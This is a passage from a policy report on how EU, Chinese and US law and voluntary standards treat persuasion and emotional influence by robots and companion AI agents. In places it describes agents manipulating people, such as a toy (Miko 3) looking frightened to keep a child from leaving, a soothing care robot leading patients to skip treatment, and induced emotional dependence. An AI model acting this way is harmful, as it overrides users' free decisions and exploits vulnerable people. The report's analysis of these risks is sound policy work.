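| EU ban on manipulative AI | Applies since February 2025 | Yes, all three, through their effect | A distorted decision and actual or likely significant harm |
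| EU limits on emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education since February 2025; other high-risk duties from December 2027 | No, only what it infers from people's bodies | That the system infers emotions or intentions from body data |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Applies since August 2026 | No | That people weren't told and it wasn't obvious |
| China's measures on humanlike interactive AI | Apply since July 2026 | Probably, if the agent is a companion | Induced dependence or a harmful, unreasonable decision |
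| California and New York laws on AI companions | In force | Not directly | A missing notice or crisis procedure |
| IEEE 7001 on transparency | Voluntary standard, 2021 | Only through records and explanations | The level of transparency reached |
| IEEE 7014 on simulated empathy | Voluntary standard, 2024 | Yes, when they respond to or simulate emotion | That the developer followed the required ethical process |
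| ISO 13482 on service robots | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Distance, mainly as a physical hazard | Evidence that the robot controls physical risks |

### The EU's ban and its high threshold

The EU AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

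The ban does not depend on words, so it could cover an agent that uses only its posture. The Act's recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but create no duties. According to one of them, virtual reality could make manipulation easier because it gives more control over what people perceive, and the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. But the ban includes the word "purposefully", so people could argue about whether it covers a habit that an agent picked up in training.

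A matched-pair test could supply part of the proof. If acceptance rises from 40% to 46%, at least 6 of every 46 buyers would have declined the warranty under the neutral delivery, though the test can't identify them. The ban also requires significant harm, and an unnecessary warranty probably doesn't qualify. The ban would more plausibly apply to a care robot whose soothing manner led patients to skip treatment. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or economic situation, but that ban also requires significant harm.

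The limits on emotion recognition concern what the agent senses. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from people's bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. Inferring that someone is afraid because they stepped back counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the step alone does not. A shop robot could therefore try to infer customers' emotions if it told them it was doing this, but it would be illegal for it to do the same to the cashier.

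This matters for companion robots such as UBTech's U1, which the company says recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). That function would be legal in a European home but would count as high-risk. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists machinery among those products, so robots may get the longer delay.

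AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out that the amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The duty is easy to check and meet, since a spoken sentence or a label is enough. But disclosure may do little to weaken the influence of a warm voice, judging by Zhou and colleagues' results on advice.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closer to regulating nonverbal behaviour. Where relevant, makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour must design them to respond to people appropriately, including through gestures, facial expressions and body movement. Makers must also reduce the psychological stress of interacting with the machine. These requirements could cover a robot that crowds people, but they set no numerical limits and don't address persuasion.

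### China's rules for AI companions

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction, through text, images, audio, video or other formats. Providers may not induce emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. Unlike the EU's ban, the wording does not require the harm to be "significant". But the measures exclude customer service without ongoing emotional interaction, so the invented sales agent would probably fall outside them.

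Their most practical rule for an embodied agent concerns goodbyes. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A companion toy that looked frightened and suggested a new game, as Miko 3 did when a tester asked to go, could break this rule. A video of the goodbye would be good evidence, and nobody would have to show what the face did to the child's decision. (A toy sold for learning might fall outside the measures.)

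Providers must also keep network logs and submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The listed topics for the assessment include training data, crisis response and complaints, but not gaze, distance or tone. Where other laws set no penalty, fines for refusing to correct a violation or for a serious violation run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, all less than the price of the cheapest U1. The authorities can also order a provider to close the service, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

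A separate Chinese draft covers digital humans, which *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) describes as figures that exist in non-physical environments. The draft would therefore apply to virtual agents but not to robots. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the government does not appear to have published a final version.

Companion robots may also need an ethics review. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by the law firm Han Kun, explains that developers need outside experts to review human-machine systems that strongly influence emotions. A reviewer could ask for a matched-pair test before the robot reaches anyone's home.

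### American state laws and voluntary standards

Two state laws on AI companions, California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) and a New York law (in force since November 2025), require notices that the companion is not human and procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's definition includes humanlike features and an ability to sustain a relationship, so a robot's expressive face could help bring it under that law. But a robot that is covered could meet both requirements entirely in words.

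In January 2026, the California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots. Under a sales ban, nobody would have to prove how a toy's frightened face affects a child, because selling the toy would itself be a violation. The ban would also remove toys that don't protest when a child leaves, such as the bear Kumma.

The voluntary standards are more specific about process. IEEE 7001 sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, and a log like the one described above could help a robot reach a higher level. However, even a fully transparent robot could stand too close to someone. IEEE 7014 covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions, so it is the most relevant standard for cues such as a sagging shoulder or a sympathetic voice. It guides developers through ethical questions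 but gives no measured threshold for undue pressure.

ISO 13482, a safety standard for service robots, focuses on reliable sensors, managing uncertainty and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor, according to *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025). Meeting these requirements helps a robot avoid hitting someone, but would not show that people feel comfortable when it stops 110 cm away or that they welcome its gaze.

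### Gaps that reviewers have found

Perlo and colleagues compared American, British and EU policies with the risks of robots that use AI. They found no adequate process for certifying robots that can move freely through homes and shops, and doubted that laboratories that now test materials and locks could certify them. They also found few tests of robots' capabilities and no laws requiring such tests. Newer benchmarks such as HazardArena have begun to provide tests for physical hazards, but not for persuasion.

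Perlo and colleagues' third concern was monitoring after release. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. Perlo and colleagues call these requirements contradictory, but a company can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year. It is less clear who should examine the data, and neither retention rule requires companies to record tone or gaze.

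Perlo and colleagues also rated policy on people's attachment to machines as severely lacking for ordinary robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual agents. They did not analyse China, and their paper predates China's measures. Those measures and the American laws on AI companions have since narrowed the gap, mainly for agents that express attachment in words.

Research has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or ethical and social questions, and the use of key safety standards in research lagged behind the technology. A regulator would therefore have much less evidence for setting a limit on gaze than for setting one on the force of a collision.

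### The case against new rules

The lack of evidence about deployed agents is also a reason to wait before setting legal limits. A limit on eye contact would probably be based on a few experiments with students, and it could make robots worse for people who rely on eye contact to know that someone is listening.

Duan and colleagues doubt that a body necessarily makes emotional influence worse. They think text and voice agents often attract more emotional projection, because users can imagine whoever they like, while a robot still looks and moves unlike a person. They accept that risks could add up as robots become more lifelike, and that robots bring new dangers to physical safety and privacy at home. If they are right, a rule that covered only agents with bodies would miss many of the agents that people become most attached to.

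Rules can also remove services that people value. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created companions from their Doubao and Qwen apps before China's measures took effect. Some of those companions may have been harmful, but nobody had to show this before the companies withdrew them. Unclear wording adds to this risk. Dong and Wang (2026), who want more precise rules rather than fewer, criticise the measures in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* for loose definitions and for leaving it unclear which companies the measures regulate.

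Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem without solving it. European consumer law against misleading and aggressive selling could also apply to robots without mentioning them. A further rule requiring detailed logs would raise costs and increase the amount of body data that companies hold.

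These objections are strongest against limits on particular gestures. They are weaker against requiring companies to test the delivery of agents that meet many people, because testing would produce the missing evidence. The cost of recruiting 770 people is a real problem for a small company, but regulators could exempt small companies. They could use a threshold like China's 100,000 monthly users, since a company with that many could give 1% of them a plain delivery and compare those 1,000 people with the rest.
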